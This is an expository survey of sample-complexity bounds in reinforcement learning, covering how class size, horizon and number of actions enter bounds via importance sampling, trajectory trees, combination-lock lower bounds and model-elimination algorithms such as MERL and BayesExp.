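# Sample complexity of reinforcement learning in large model classes: dependence on class size, horizon and number of actions

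## The learning problem and the quantities in the bounds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns how to act in an unknown environment by trying actions and recording the rewards. Its sample complexity is the amount of this experience the learner needs before it can act nearly as well as possible. If the environment has only a few distinct situations, the learner can try every action in each of them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers this "tabular" case at book length. Researchers settled several of its basic limits only very recently.

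A robot that sees through a camera may never see the same image twice, so it has to generalise from the situations it has met to new ones. The usual approach is to search a large class of candidates, such as every setting of a neural network's weights, for a good one. Theorems about this kind of learning give bounds on the sample complexity in terms of the size of the class, the number of steps over which the learner acts, and the number of actions available at each step. How much each of the three matters varies widely between theorems, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

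### Episodes, policies and values

The standard setting is the episodic Markov decision process. It has a set of states, A actions, a horizon H (the number of steps in an episode) and a distribution over first states. At each step the learner sees the current state and picks an action. The environment then draws a reward and the next state from distributions that depend only on that state and action, which is the "Markov" condition. After H steps the episode ends and a new one begins from a newly drawn first state. The record of one episode, (s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_H, a_H, r_H), is called a trajectory, and the bounds count samples in trajectories.

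A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode in which the learner follows it, and an optimal policy has the highest value. It is convenient to include the step number in the state, as Li (2025) does in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on learning from policy classes. A policy can then behave differently early and late in the episode, and a single deterministic policy is optimal from every state.

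Throughout, the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1. Values therefore lie in the same range for any horizon, and an error of 0.1 is a tenth of that range. Li uses this normalisation, but many papers allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so their error and horizon factors need converting before comparison.

The learner's task is to return a policy π̂ that satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ max V(π) − ε

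where the maximum runs over the policies in the class, and to do so with probability at least 1 − δ. The number ε is the accuracy and δ the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. Some chance of failure is unavoidable, since the learner may simply be unlucky in the episodes it draws. The sample complexity is the number of trajectories that the best algorithm needs to meet this criterion in every environment that the assumptions allow.

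### Three kinds of class

The candidates can be of three kinds. A policy class Π contains rules for choosing actions. A value-function class F contains functions that predict the remaining reward from each state and action. A model class M contains environments, each with its own transition and reward probabilities.

In a maze, a model is a map. A value function gives, for every cell and move, the chance of reaching the exit in the time left. A policy specifies which move to make in each cell. The map is enough to compute these chances, which are enough to choose the moves.

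The calculation that leads from the map to the arrows is planning, and it runs backwards from the last step. Write Q⋆ₕ(s, a) for the expected reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. At the last step this is just the expected immediate reward. At every earlier step it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation

Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = E[ r + max Q⋆ₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

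where s′ is the random next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Once the learner has Q⋆ for all steps, it acts optimally by taking an action with the largest Q⋆ in each state. None of this costs any samples, because the probabilities are written into the candidate model. Each model in M therefore yields one value function, and each value function yields one policy (given some rule for ties), so a model class induces a value-function class and a policy class that are no larger than itself.

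As Li points out, a model cannot be recovered from its optimal policy, because very different environments can share the same one. A learner that starts from a model class therefore has more information than one that starts from the induced policies. Whether it can use that information to learn from fewer samples is one of the main points on which the theorems differ.

How much the learner can infer from a class also depends on whether the class is realizable. A model class is realizable if it contains the actual environment, a value-function class if it contains Q⋆, and a policy class if it contains an optimal policy. Planning in each model of a realizable model class gives a realizable value-function class, and the greedy policies for those value functions form a realizable policy class. Agnostic learning does not assume realizability, and the learner competes with the best policy in the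 class, which may be poor.

Li's case for the agnostic approach is partly practical. Realizability is hard to verify, and in some cases the guarantees fail if the class is even slightly wrong. An optimal policy can also be simple when the environment's dynamics are extremely complicated. The argument for assuming realizability is that errors compound over an episode, since a bad choice at step 3 changes which states the learner reaches at step 4. Realizability is the main tool for limiting this compounding, so a learner without it will probably need more samples.

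The learning problem also depends on what access the learner has to the environment. With online access, the learner can only run whole episodes. It submits a policy, the environment draws a first state, and the learner receives the resulting trajectory. To return to a state it saw at step 10, it must play the first nine steps again, and it may not reach that state. A generative model is a simulator that returns one sampled reward and next state for any state s and action a the learner chooses. The learner can simulate an episode with H such queries, so online learning is at least as hard as learning with a generative model, up to a factor of H. A proof that a problem is hard with a generative model therefore also applies to online access.

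### Where the logarithm of the class size comes from

Nearly every bound in this field contains the logarithm of the number of candidates. The reason is easiest to see in supervised learning, which involves no exploration. Suppose the learner has n independently drawn labelled examples and a finite class F of classifiers. It counts each classifier's mistakes on the examples and keeps the one with the fewest.

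Hoeffding's inequality says that an average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 strays from its expectation by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For one fixed classifier this bounds the gap between the measured error rate and the true one. The learner, though, picks its classifier after seeing the data, so the measurement has to be accurate for all of them at once. The union bound handles this crudely: the chance that at least one of |F| measurements goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2|F|·exp(−2nt²). Setting that equal to δ and solving gives

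t = √( log(2|F|/δ) / 2n ).

With every measurement within t of the truth, the chosen classifier can look better than it is by at most t, and the best classifier can look worse than it is by at most t. The learner loses at most 2t. Putting 2t = ε yields

n = 2·log(2|F|/δ) / ε²

which is the form that Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give in *Reinforcement Learning*, a draft textbook, under the name "Occam's razor" bound.

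For a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5 and the bound requires 3,501 examples. Doubling the class to two million adds 2·log(2)/ε², or about 139 examples. Squaring it, to a trillion candidates, raises the total only to about 6,264. Improving accuracy increases the requirement much more, since halving ε multiplies it by four. The requirement grows slowly with class size because the failure probability of each measurement shrinks exponentially in n, so a modest number of extra examples offsets a large number of extra candidates.

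Realistic classes are enormous. A network with p weights, each stored in b bits, has up to 2 to the power pb possible settings. A bound that grows with the number of candidates is then useless, while one that grows with the logarithm of that number scales with the number of weights. Bounds for infinite classes replace the logarithm with other measures of richness, such as covering numbers (how many functions it takes to approximate every member of the class) or the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension.

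Realizability can improve the dependence on accuracy when accuracy is measured by squared loss. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) contrasts the general rate, an excess loss of about √(log|F|/n), with a "fast" rate of log|F|/n for regression with squared loss when the class contains the true regression function. But this excess loss is a squared distance, so reducing the typical prediction error to ε means reducing the loss to ε². That takes about log|F|/ε² samples, the same number the general rate requires for an excess loss of ε.

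### One step: the contextual bandit

The derivation worked because each example tested all the classifiers. Once the learner knows the true label, it can check any classifier's prediction against it. In *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, Chaudhry and Ren call this data reuse the key enabler of generalisation. In reinforcement learning, such reuse may not be possible.

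The simplest case is H = 1, known as the contextual bandit. For example, a doctor sees a patient (the state, here called the context), picks one of A treatments and observes how the patient fares. The doctor does not observe how the patient would have fared on the other treatments, so this patient's outcome does not test a policy that would have prescribed one of them.

Choosing actions at random lets the learner reuse data across policies again, though it makes the estimates noisier. Suppose the learner picks uniformly at random from the A actions for n rounds. To estimate the value of a policy π, it multiplies the reward by A in each round where the random action matches the one π would have taken, counts every other round as zero, and averages over all n rounds. This is the simplest form of importance sampling. Because a match has probability 1/A, multiplying by A makes the average correct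 in expectation for every policy, so a single batch of data serves the whole class.

The price shows up in the variance. One round contributes A·r with probability 1/A and zero otherwise. Its mean is r, but its mean square is A·r², which can be as large as A. Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, combined with the same union bound, then gives

n ≈ 8A·log(2|Π|/δ) / ε²

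up to a small correction. The order of growth is A·log|Π|/ε². For a million policies, ten actions and the same ε and δ as before, this comes to about 142,000 rounds, against 3,501 if the doctor could see the outcome of all ten treatments for every patient. The refinement matters here. Hoeffding's inequality looks only at the range of the reweighted reward, which runs from 0 to A, and leads to A² in place of A: about 350,000 rounds with ten actions, and 35 million against 1.4 million with a hundred. Agarwal and colleagues argue by way of Hoeffding and print the first power all the same, but their own error bound, solved for n, gives the square. The first power is correct; it just needs the variance argument.

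In general, a cleverer way of choosing actions cannot avoid the factor A. For the class of all rules from C contexts to A actions, whose log size is C·log A, *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2022) gives a sample complexity of A·(C + log(1/δ))/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of actions multiplies the log class size. The two also multiply in bounds on regret, the total reward that a learner forgoes while learning. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives an upper bound of order √(AT·log|Π|) on the regret over T rounds and a lower bound that is smaller only by a factor of √(log A).

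The factor does shrink when rewards are rare. Suppose the actions are labels for an image and only the correct label pays. Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, treat the general case in which the rewards of all the actions in any context add up to at most s. They prove that

(s/ε² + A/ε)·log(|Π|/δ)

samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better. Earlier bounds of this type carried an additive term of A⁹. With a thousand labels, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the factor in front of the logarithm falls from ten million to 110,000, leaving constants aside. One of their two methods works directly on the variance. The learner first spends about A/ε rounds finding a better way to randomise than the uniform one, under which the reweighted estimate has variance of about s + εA for every policy in the class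 at once, and then applies Bernstein's inequality as before. Dividing that variance by ε² gives the two terms of the bound. Without a limit on the rewards, s can be as large as A and the old rate returns.

The learner can avoid reweighting by running each policy in the class separately, averaging the rewards it collects, and keeping the policy with the best average. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that this takes about |Π|/ε² trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, each policy needs its own 3,501 episodes, so a million policies need 3.5 billion, and doubling the class doubles the total. The total doesn't depend on the number of actions, which makes this the better method for a very small class. With two policies and a thousand actions, for example, running both takes far fewer episodes than acting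 at random and waiting for matches. Using the constants above, the two methods need the same number of episodes when there are about four policies per action.

Testing policies one at a time also has the advantage that the number of episodes needed does not depend on the horizon H, because a policy's total reward lies between 0 and 1 however long the episode is. With random play, a trajectory tests a policy only if the two agree at every step, so the factor A becomes A^H. For longer episodes, the number of episodes therefore grows with the number of policies under the first method and with the number of action sequences under the second, and both numbers are usually enormous. The question for H > 1 is what quantity can replace A, and what the learner must assume about its class or environment to keep that quantity small.

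## Uniformly random play: exponential in the horizon, logarithmic in the policy class

The doctor compared a million treatment rules on one batch of patients by acting at random, and the same method works for episodes of any length. It needs no assumption about the environment, but each step multiplies the number of episodes needed by A. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) analysed the method in a very general setting, where the learner sees only a partial observation of each state and a policy may depend on everything observed so far.

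### One batch of episodes for every policy

Take a finite class Π of deterministic policies. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Play n episodes, choosing every action uniformly at random, and record the trajectories.
2. For each policy π, keep the trajectories that π agrees with, meaning that at every step π would have chosen the action the learner actually took.
3. Add up the total rewards of the kept trajectories, multiply by A^H and divide by n. The result is the estimate of V(π).
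4. Return the policy with the highest estimate.

Only the first step uses the environment. The rest is bookkeeping, although for a large class it is a great deal of bookkeeping.

To see that the estimate is correct on average, split the probability of a trajectory τ into the environment's part and the learner's part. Let P(τ) be the product of the environment's probabilities: those of the first state, of each reward and of each next state, given the actions in τ. The policy π produces τ with probability P(τ) if it agrees with τ, and never otherwise. Random play produces τ with probability P(τ)/A^H. Write R(τ) for the total reward and let the indicator 1[π, τ] equal 1 if π agrees with τ and 0 if not. The expected contribution of one random trajectory is then

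Σ (P(τ)/A^H) · A^H · 1[π, τ] · R(τ) = Σ P(τ) · 1[π, τ] · R(τ) = V(π)

where the sums run over all trajectories. The learner never needs to know P(τ), because it is the same under random play and under π. The Markov condition plays no part in the argument either, so the method also works when the learner cannot see the full state.

The variance follows from the same calculation with the contribution squared. The weight A^H now appears twice and the division by A^H only once:

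Σ (P(τ)/A^H) · A^(2H) · 1[π, τ] · R(τ)² ≤ A^H · V(π) ≤ A^H.

The first inequality holds because R(τ)² is at most R(τ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Bernstein's inequality and the union bound then work exactly as they did for one step, and give

n ≈ 8·A^H·log(2|Π|/δ) / ε²

up to a small correction. The order is A^H·log|Π|/ε².

A learner that plays too few episodes tends to return a policy whose value it has overestimated. Suppose each episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and the learner plays a million random episodes. There are 1,048,576 action sequences, so a policy matches about one episode on average. A policy with no matches gets an estimate of 0, and one with a single match whose total reward was 1 gets about 1.05, which is more than any policy's true value. In a class of a million policies, some will match several high-reward episodes by luck, and the algorithm will probably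 return one of those.

Kearns and colleagues use a slightly different estimate, the plain average reward of the kept trajectories, which stays between 0 and 1. They show that a kept trajectory has the same distribution as one generated by following π, so n only has to be large enough to leave enough trajectories for every policy. For two actions and total reward at most 1, they prove that 8·2^H·log(2|Π|/δ)/ε² random episodes are enough to estimate every policy's value to within ε.

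Their bound for infinite classes, which uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension in place of log|Π|, grows with 4^H. The proof measures the unweighted averages to within ε/2^H but doesn't use their tiny variances. As in the one-step problem, a variance argument brings the factor back to 2^H, up to logarithmic factors.

### Trajectory trees

A generative model lets the learner organise its data better. The other method of Kearns and colleagues starts from an initial state and uses the model to sample one reward and next state for each of the A actions. It then does the same at each of the A new states, and so on for H steps, building a tree with A^H paths from root to leaf. To test a policy, the learner follows the policy's choices from the root to a leaf. The total reward along that path is one unbiased sample of the policy's value.

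Each tree gives a sample, between 0 and 1, of every policy's value, so the supervised bound applies unchanged, with trees in place of examples. For a million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 3,501 trees, whatever the horizon.

The exponential factor is now in the size of each tree. With two actions and 20 steps, one tree takes 2,097,150 calls to the simulator, and 3,501 trees take about 7.3 billion. Using the simulator for random episodes would take about forty times as many calls, since the formula above gives 14.7 billion episodes of 20 calls each. A factor of ten comes from the paths in a tree sharing their early steps, and a factor of four from the lower noise.

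Kearns and colleagues suggest adding a branch to a tree only when a policy under test reaches it, rather than building the whole tree. Testing one policy then takes at most H calls per tree. If the learner searches the class by local improvements and tests few policies, the number of calls no longer has the exponential factor, although the search may stop at a policy that is only locally best. An exhaustive search adds at most H branches per policy to each tree, so it takes at most |Π|·H calls per tree, or the size of the full tree if that is smaller.

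In the conference version of the paper, Kearns and colleagues also cite work by Ng and Jordan that uses a stronger simulator, one that takes its random numbers as input. The learner can then fix lists of random numbers and run every policy on them. The length of the lists needs to grow only polynomially with H. This limits the random numbers needed, not the calls to the simulator, and each policy still needs its own run on each list.

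Trajectory trees grow exponentially because every sequence of actions leads to a new node. If the environment has few states, many branches reach the same state. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, use this overlap to connect trajectory trees to certainty equivalence, one of the simplest methods for small environments. The learner samples every state-action pair N times, takes the observed frequencies as the true transition probabilities, and plans in the resulting model.

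They observe that this amounts to averaging over a very large number of merged trees. Choosing one of the N recorded samples for each state and action defines a deterministic environment, which they call a "world", where every policy follows a single path. With the step number included in the state, there are S·A state-action pairs and so N^(SA) worlds. A policy's value in the estimated model is its average value over all these worlds. Worlds can share samples, so they are not independent, but a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent variables still applies. The rest of the proof follows the one for trees.

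There are A^S deterministic policies on S states, so the log class size is S·log A, and the argument gives a total of about

S·A·(S·log A + log(1/δ)) / ε²

simulator calls. The paper lets total reward grow up to H and counts S separately at each step; the formula here is converted to total reward at most 1 and to states that include the step number. When δ is very small the second term dominates. The bound then improves on the previous one for certainty equivalence by a factor of H, and it matches a lower bound that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also prove. For larger δ the square of S makes it weaker than some earlier bounds. Either way the exponential factor has gone, and the number of states has taken its place.

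### The combination lock

Without relying on a small number of states, even a cleverer learner cannot avoid the factor A^H in general. The standard example is the combination lock, where an episode gives a reward of 1 if the learner's H actions match a hidden sequence and 0 otherwise. A learner that gets 0 can rule out only the sequence it tried, and cannot tell whether it went wrong at the first step or only at the last. On average it has to try about half of the A^H sequences.

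Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, add noise to this construction to obtain the dependence on ε. Each step has a good state and a bad state, which look identical to the learner. The correct action leads from one good state to the next. Any other action leads to a bad state, and from there every action leads to another bad state. The only reward comes at the end and is Bernoulli, with mean 1/2 + ε if all H actions were correct and 1/2 otherwise.

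The learner therefore gets information only from the final coin flip. Its problem is equivalent to a multi-armed bandit problem with A^H arms, one of which gives a reward slightly more often than the rest. The policy class contains one policy for each action sequence, and finding a policy within ε of the best means finding the best arm.

The proof compares this situation with one in which every coin is fair. Let K = A^H and suppose the learner plays T episodes. Averaged over the possible positions of the good machine, it tries that machine only T/K times. Each trial of a coin with bias ε gives very little evidence that the coin is unfair, an amount of order ε², and trials of all the other machines give none. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the learner's chance of naming the right machine is at most

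1/K + ½·√(8ε²T/K).

For T = K/(72ε²), the first term is at most 1/2 and the second is 1/6, so the learner succeeds with probability at most 2/3. Any algorithm that succeeds with higher probability therefore needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes.

If the learner could see whether its state was good or bad, the lock would be easy to solve. It would try actions at the first step until it reached a good state, then do the same at the second step, and so on. Finding the path would take at most about A·H episodes, plus on the order of A/ε² more to identify the last action, whose effect shows only in the reward. With two actions and 20 steps, the path would take at most about 40 episodes to find, even though there are about a million action sequences.

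Rich observations can remove this advantage even when each one fully determines the state. If every visit to a state produces a new camera image, a learner with no assumption about which features matter cannot tell which images show the same state. Li uses this difficulty to prove lower bounds, some of which hold even for a learner that can restart from states it has already visited.

*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) gives a version with no hidden information. The environment is a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state, and one of the A^H leaves gives ε more reward than the others. The learner always knows its state, but this doesn't help because only the leaves are informative and it has to test them one by one. A generative model doesn't help much either, because it lets the learner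 skip the H steps to a leaf but leaves the number of leaves the same.

The tree also shows that realizability alone does not remove the exponential dependence on the horizon. Each position of the good leaf gives one optimal value function, so the class of all A^H of these functions contains the true one, and its log size is only H·log A. The learner still needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes, because the candidates differ only in the position of the good leaf.

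Locks are also a problem for gradient methods. Kearns and colleagues give a procedure that estimates the gradient of a policy's value with limited noise, but warn that the gradient may be exponentially small in H. If only one leaf gives a reward, a policy that acts nearly at random needs about 2^H attempts to reach it once, and until then the gradient estimate gives no direction for improvement.

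The lower bound for a single lock is on the order of A^H/ε², without the factor log|Π|. Suppose instead that the first state shows one of C labels, drawn at random, and each label has its own lock. An episode with one label gives no information about the other locks, and a good policy must open most of them, so the learner needs on the order of C·A^H/ε² episodes. If Π contains every way to assign an action sequence to each label, then log|Π| = C·H·log A. The dependence on log|Π| is therefore necessary up to a factor of H·log A, and random play is within that factor of the best possible for this class. When H = 1, the construction is a contextual bandit with C contexts.

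### Random play against separate tests

The lock proves that A^H is unavoidable when the class contains a policy for every sequence and the environment has enough states. If either is smaller, a smaller lock gives a correspondingly smaller bound. Jia and colleagues state the general result, which they credit to Krishnamurthy and colleagues. There are policy classes for which any algorithm, even one with a generative model, needs at least on the order of

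min(A^H, |Π|, S·A) / ε²

samples, where S is the number of states. They call it a no-free-lunch theorem, after the results in supervised learning that rule out a learner that does well without any restriction on the class.

Known algorithms roughly attain each term in the minimum. Random play attains the first term and testing each policy separately attains the second, both up to logarithmic factors. Methods for small environments attain the third, with an extra factor of H in Jia and colleagues' version but not in Li's restatement. The theorem concerns the worst class of a given size, and its bound does not hold for some very large classes.

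The table compares the first two methods for two actions, a million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, using the constants derived earlier. The last column gives min(A^H, |Π|)/ε², assuming there are too many states for the third term to matter. The proof for the lock guarantees 1/72 of that figure.

| Horizon | Action sequences | Episodes, random play | Episodes, separate tests | Order of the lower bound |
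|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 14.3 million | 3.5 billion | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 14.7 billion | 3.5 billion | 100 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 15 trillion | 3.5 billion | 100 million |

Random play needs about 240 times fewer episodes than separate tests when the horizon is ten steps, but about 4,300 times more when it is thirty. The number of action sequences equals the number of policies when H = log|Π|/log A, which here is log₂(10⁶), or about 20. At that horizon random play still needs four times as many episodes because of constant factors, so the crossover comes earlier, at 18 steps. With ten actions instead of two, it would come after five or six.

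The number of episodes that random play needs grows much faster with the horizon than with the size of the policy class. At ten steps, squaring the class from a million policies to a trillion raises the number from 14.3 million to 25.7 million. Adding an eleventh step while keeping the class at a million policies raises it from 14.3 million to 28.7 million.

For classes of realistic size, the crossover hardly matters because random play becomes impractical at much shorter horizons. A very small neural network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000 settings, so with two actions and any horizon up to about 16,000 steps, random play needs fewer episodes than testing each policy separately. But it already needs about 10²² episodes at 50 steps.

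## A finite list of arbitrary environments: linear in the number of models

In the tree version of the combination lock, the learner has to test the A^H candidate models one by one, even though the true model is among them. No finite list of models is much harder than this for its size. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) shows that if the true environment is one of N known models, a learner can keep its errors roughly proportional to N, however complicated the models are.

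In their setting, the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history, so the environment need not be Markov. The learner has one continuous interaction with the environment, with no episodes or restarts. A reward k steps ahead is discounted by a factor of γ^k, so the effective horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps. Lattimore and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so the discounted total can reach 1/(1−γ). The bounds below multiply values and ε by 1−γ so that total reward again lies between 0 and 1.

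Without restarts, the learner can't practise first and return a policy later. Lattimore and colleagues instead count the time steps at which the learner's expected future reward is more than ε below the best achievable from the same history. The sample complexity is a number that this count exceeds with probability at most δ.

Counting errors this way can understate disasters. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent which destroys itself makes no further errors, because nothing it could do afterwards would be better. They also give an example in which one action leads to maximal reward forever and another to minimal reward forever, with no clue as to which is which, so no learner can guarantee a good outcome.

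### Exploring where the models disagree

The deterministic case is simpler. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) uses a learner that follows whichever remaining model predicts the most reward and eliminates models that the observations contradict. As long as nothing contradicts the chosen model, the learner receives the predicted reward, which is at least what the true optimal policy would earn. Each contradiction eliminates at least the chosen model, so there are at most N−1 contradictions, and each leads to about one effective horizon of suboptimal steps.

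In a random environment, one surprising observation proves little and the learner needs statistics. It can't count how often an action led to a given state, since no history ever repeats. Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), uses total rewards instead:

1. Take the optimal policy of each surviving model, and compute the reward that every surviving model predicts for it over the next d steps.
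2. Find the policy for which the highest and lowest predictions are furthest apart.
3. If they differ by more than ε/4, follow that policy for d steps. Record how far the actual reward fell below the highest prediction and how far it rose above the lowest.
4. Otherwise, follow the optimal policy of the first surviving model for one step.
5. Discard a model once its recorded errors add up to more than chance would explain.

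The length d is the effective horizon times log(8/ε). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 it is about 438 steps.

Suppose the two extreme predictions for a policy are 0.9 and 0.3, and its true value is 0.7. The first model's expected recorded error is 0.2 and the second's is 0.4. As long as the true model has not been discarded, its prediction lies between the extremes, so neither expected error is negative and at least one is half the gap or more. If the true model is one of the two, its expected error is zero. Azuma's inequality is a version of Hoeffding's for sums whose terms may depend on the past. It implies that the true model's errors over E trials add up to more than √(2E·log(E/δ′)) with probability at most δ′/E. MERL uses this threshold, with δ′ a small fraction of δ, so it is unlikely ever to discard the true model.

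When MERL is not exploring, the remaining models all give nearly the same value to every policy it evaluates. The true model is one of them, so the policy with the highest value in any remaining model is nearly optimal in the true environment.

### Counting the errors

A false model that was off by ε/8 in every trial would cross the threshold after about 128·log(E/δ′)/ε² trials. With N models, the total would be of order N·log N/ε² trials.

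The complication is that the learner doesn't know which of the two models in a trial is wrong. A false model can take part in many trials in which its own prediction is accurate, and these dilute the evidence against it. Let E_ν be the number of trials of model ν, F_ν the number in which it is off by at least ε/8, and E the total over all models. Each exploration phase is a trial of two models, at least one of which is off, so the F_ν add up to at least E/2. An averaging argument then shows that some model has

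F_ν ≥ √( E·E_ν / 4N ).

Its errors add up to about ε·F_ν/8, and it is kept only while this sum is below √(2E_ν·log(E_ν/δ′)). Setting the two equal cancels E_ν outside the logarithm and limits E to about 512·N·log(E/δ′)/ε².

Lattimore and colleagues get N·log²N from the way they solve this last condition, in which E appears on both sides. The condition has the form x ≥ a·log(bx), and they take x = 4a·log²(ab). But x = 2a·log(ab) also satisfies it, and their proof then gives N·log N.

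The learner can also err outside an exploration phase, when it is following a good policy but is likely to start exploring soon. This can't happen often without exploration starting, so the number of such errors is at most the number of exploration steps times constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring logarithms of 1/ε and 1/δ, MERL errs on about N·log²N/ε² stretches of d steps. This count does not depend on the number of actions, and the horizon affects only the length of each stretch.

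If the learner could restart the environment, this rate would be easy to reach, because each model has one optimal policy and testing N policies separately takes on the order of N·log N/ε² episodes. MERL achieves nearly the same rate when the learner cannot repeat a test from the same starting point.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, give a simpler algorithm, BayesExp, whose bound has a single logarithm of N. The learner averages the models' predictions, weighting each by how well it has predicted so far. It explores when a surviving model's forecast for some optimal policy differs from this average by more than ε/4, measured in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Each model has a counter for its squared distance from the average, and BayesExp discards the model when the counter exceeds log(4N/δ²). The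 true model's counter probably stays below that limit, because the weighted average quickly comes to predict almost as well as the true model. Every exploration phase adds at least ε²/16 to some surviving model's counter, so there can be at most

16·N·log(4N/δ²) / ε²

of them. For a million models, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 34 billion phases, ten times the 3.5 billion episodes for separate tests. Including the errors outside exploration multiplies the bound by 26.

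The factor N arises in this argument only because each phase is guaranteed to add to just one model's counter. If every phase added ε²/16 to the counters of all the false models, 16·log(4N/δ²)/ε² phases (about 34,000 in the example) would eliminate them all.

### Why the factor N is necessary

For some lists no algorithm can do much better. Lattimore and colleagues construct N environments, each with N actions, that differ in a single decision. In environment k, action k is slightly better than the rest at that decision. This is a bandit problem with N arms, and any learner makes on the order of N·log(1/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)) errors.

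The example has as many actions as models, but having few actions would not help in general. The combination lock already gives a list of 2^H models with two actions. Lattimore and Hutter's example also uses two actions, and it explains the factor log N. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives slightly less on average until some switching time and slightly more afterwards, and the N models differ only in when the switch comes. To notice the switch, the learner has to keep trying the second action, and each try before the switch is an error. The learner has about N chances to miss the switch, so its probability of missing it each time must be at most about δ/N. That takes about log(N/δ)/ε² tries per period and N·log(N/δ)/ε² in all. An ordinary bandit with N arms needs only about N/ε² for fixed δ, because nothing changes over time.

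### Infinite classes

An infinite class is learnable if it is compact, which roughly means that, for any given accuracy, a finite number of models approximates every model in the class. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. If N balls of radius ε cover the class, a version of MERL that tests and discards whole balls has the same bound as before, for an accuracy of 2ε.

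For non-compact classes there may be no finite bound. For example, the class of all environments contains, for every learner, an environment where that learner errs infinitely often, and restricting the class to computable environments doesn't help. Some non-compact classes still allow guarantees in the limit. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) gives one for any countable class. The learner repeatedly samples a model from its current beliefs and follows that model's optimal policy. Its expected value converges to the optimum, but with no guaranteed rate.

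Even for compact classes, the bound is usually far too large to be useful. Covering a class with p real parameters takes on the order of (1/ε)^p balls, so a bound linear in the size of the cover is exponential in the number of parameters. In supervised learning, the bound would depend only on the logarithm of the cover's size, which is proportional to p. Lattimore and colleagues note the same problem for small Markov environments, where their bound is exponential in the number of states although the true dependence is at most quadratic. In these environments, a single observed transition helps distinguish between all models that assign it different probabilities, but the general bound does not use this.

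### The halving argument and where it fails

In pure prediction, the error bounds depend on the number of models N only through log N. Suppose the models are deterministic, each predicts yes or no in every round, and one of them is always right. The learner follows the majority of the surviving models and then discards those that were wrong. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of the surviving models are too, so it makes at most log₂N mistakes. For a million models, that is 19. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives a lower bound of the same order. If no model is perfect, the learner can weight the models by their past performance. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) states that such a learner loses at most 4√(T·log N) more than the best model over T rounds. In both cases, the learner sees how every model did in every round.

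The lock shows why this doesn't carry over to control. Suppose the learner uses halving to predict whether its next attempt will open the lock. All but one of the models predict that it won't, so the majority prediction is correct until the lock opens. The learner makes at most one wrong prediction, but it may make N−1 attempts without reward, because each failure eliminates only the model that predicted success for that sequence.

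To act well, the learner has to know which of its predictions it can trust, and that takes more data than predicting well. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a class of 2ⁿ rules, each of which labels exactly one input positive. A learner that predicts negative until it sees the positive input makes one mistake, but a learner that may answer only when it is certain can need 2ⁿ−1 examples before it answers. For random environments, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) bounds the number of times such a learner abstains by order N·log(N/δ)/ε², even though the learner chooses no actions. BayesExp has the same rate.

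Some lists are structured so that one observation can rule out many models. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) obtain bounds linear in the number of "laws" for deterministic environments built from laws that each predict part of what happens. If an environment has 20 parts and each part follows one of two laws, there are 40 laws but about a million environments. An observation that contradicts one law eliminates half of the original list.

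### Dynamical systems in which every model is tested at once

Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, obtain a logarithm for systems with continuous states and actions. The next state is f(x, u) plus Gaussian noise, where x is the current state and u the action, a vector with d_u components. The learner has m candidates for f, one of them correct, and again a single run without restarts. Muehlebach and colleagues write N for the time horizon, the total number of steps in the run, which is T below. They bound the regret, here the extra cost over those T steps compared with the long-run cost of the policy designed for the true model, by order

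d_u·(ln T + ln m) / Δ

where Δ measures how easily the learner can tell the models apart. Costs are per step and have no upper limit, so the result does not convert into a number of trajectories with total reward at most 1.

After each step, the learner updates the squared prediction error of all m models. Every M steps it draws a model, with a probability that falls exponentially with the model's accumulated error, and follows that model's policy. It also adds random noise to every action and gradually reduces the noise.

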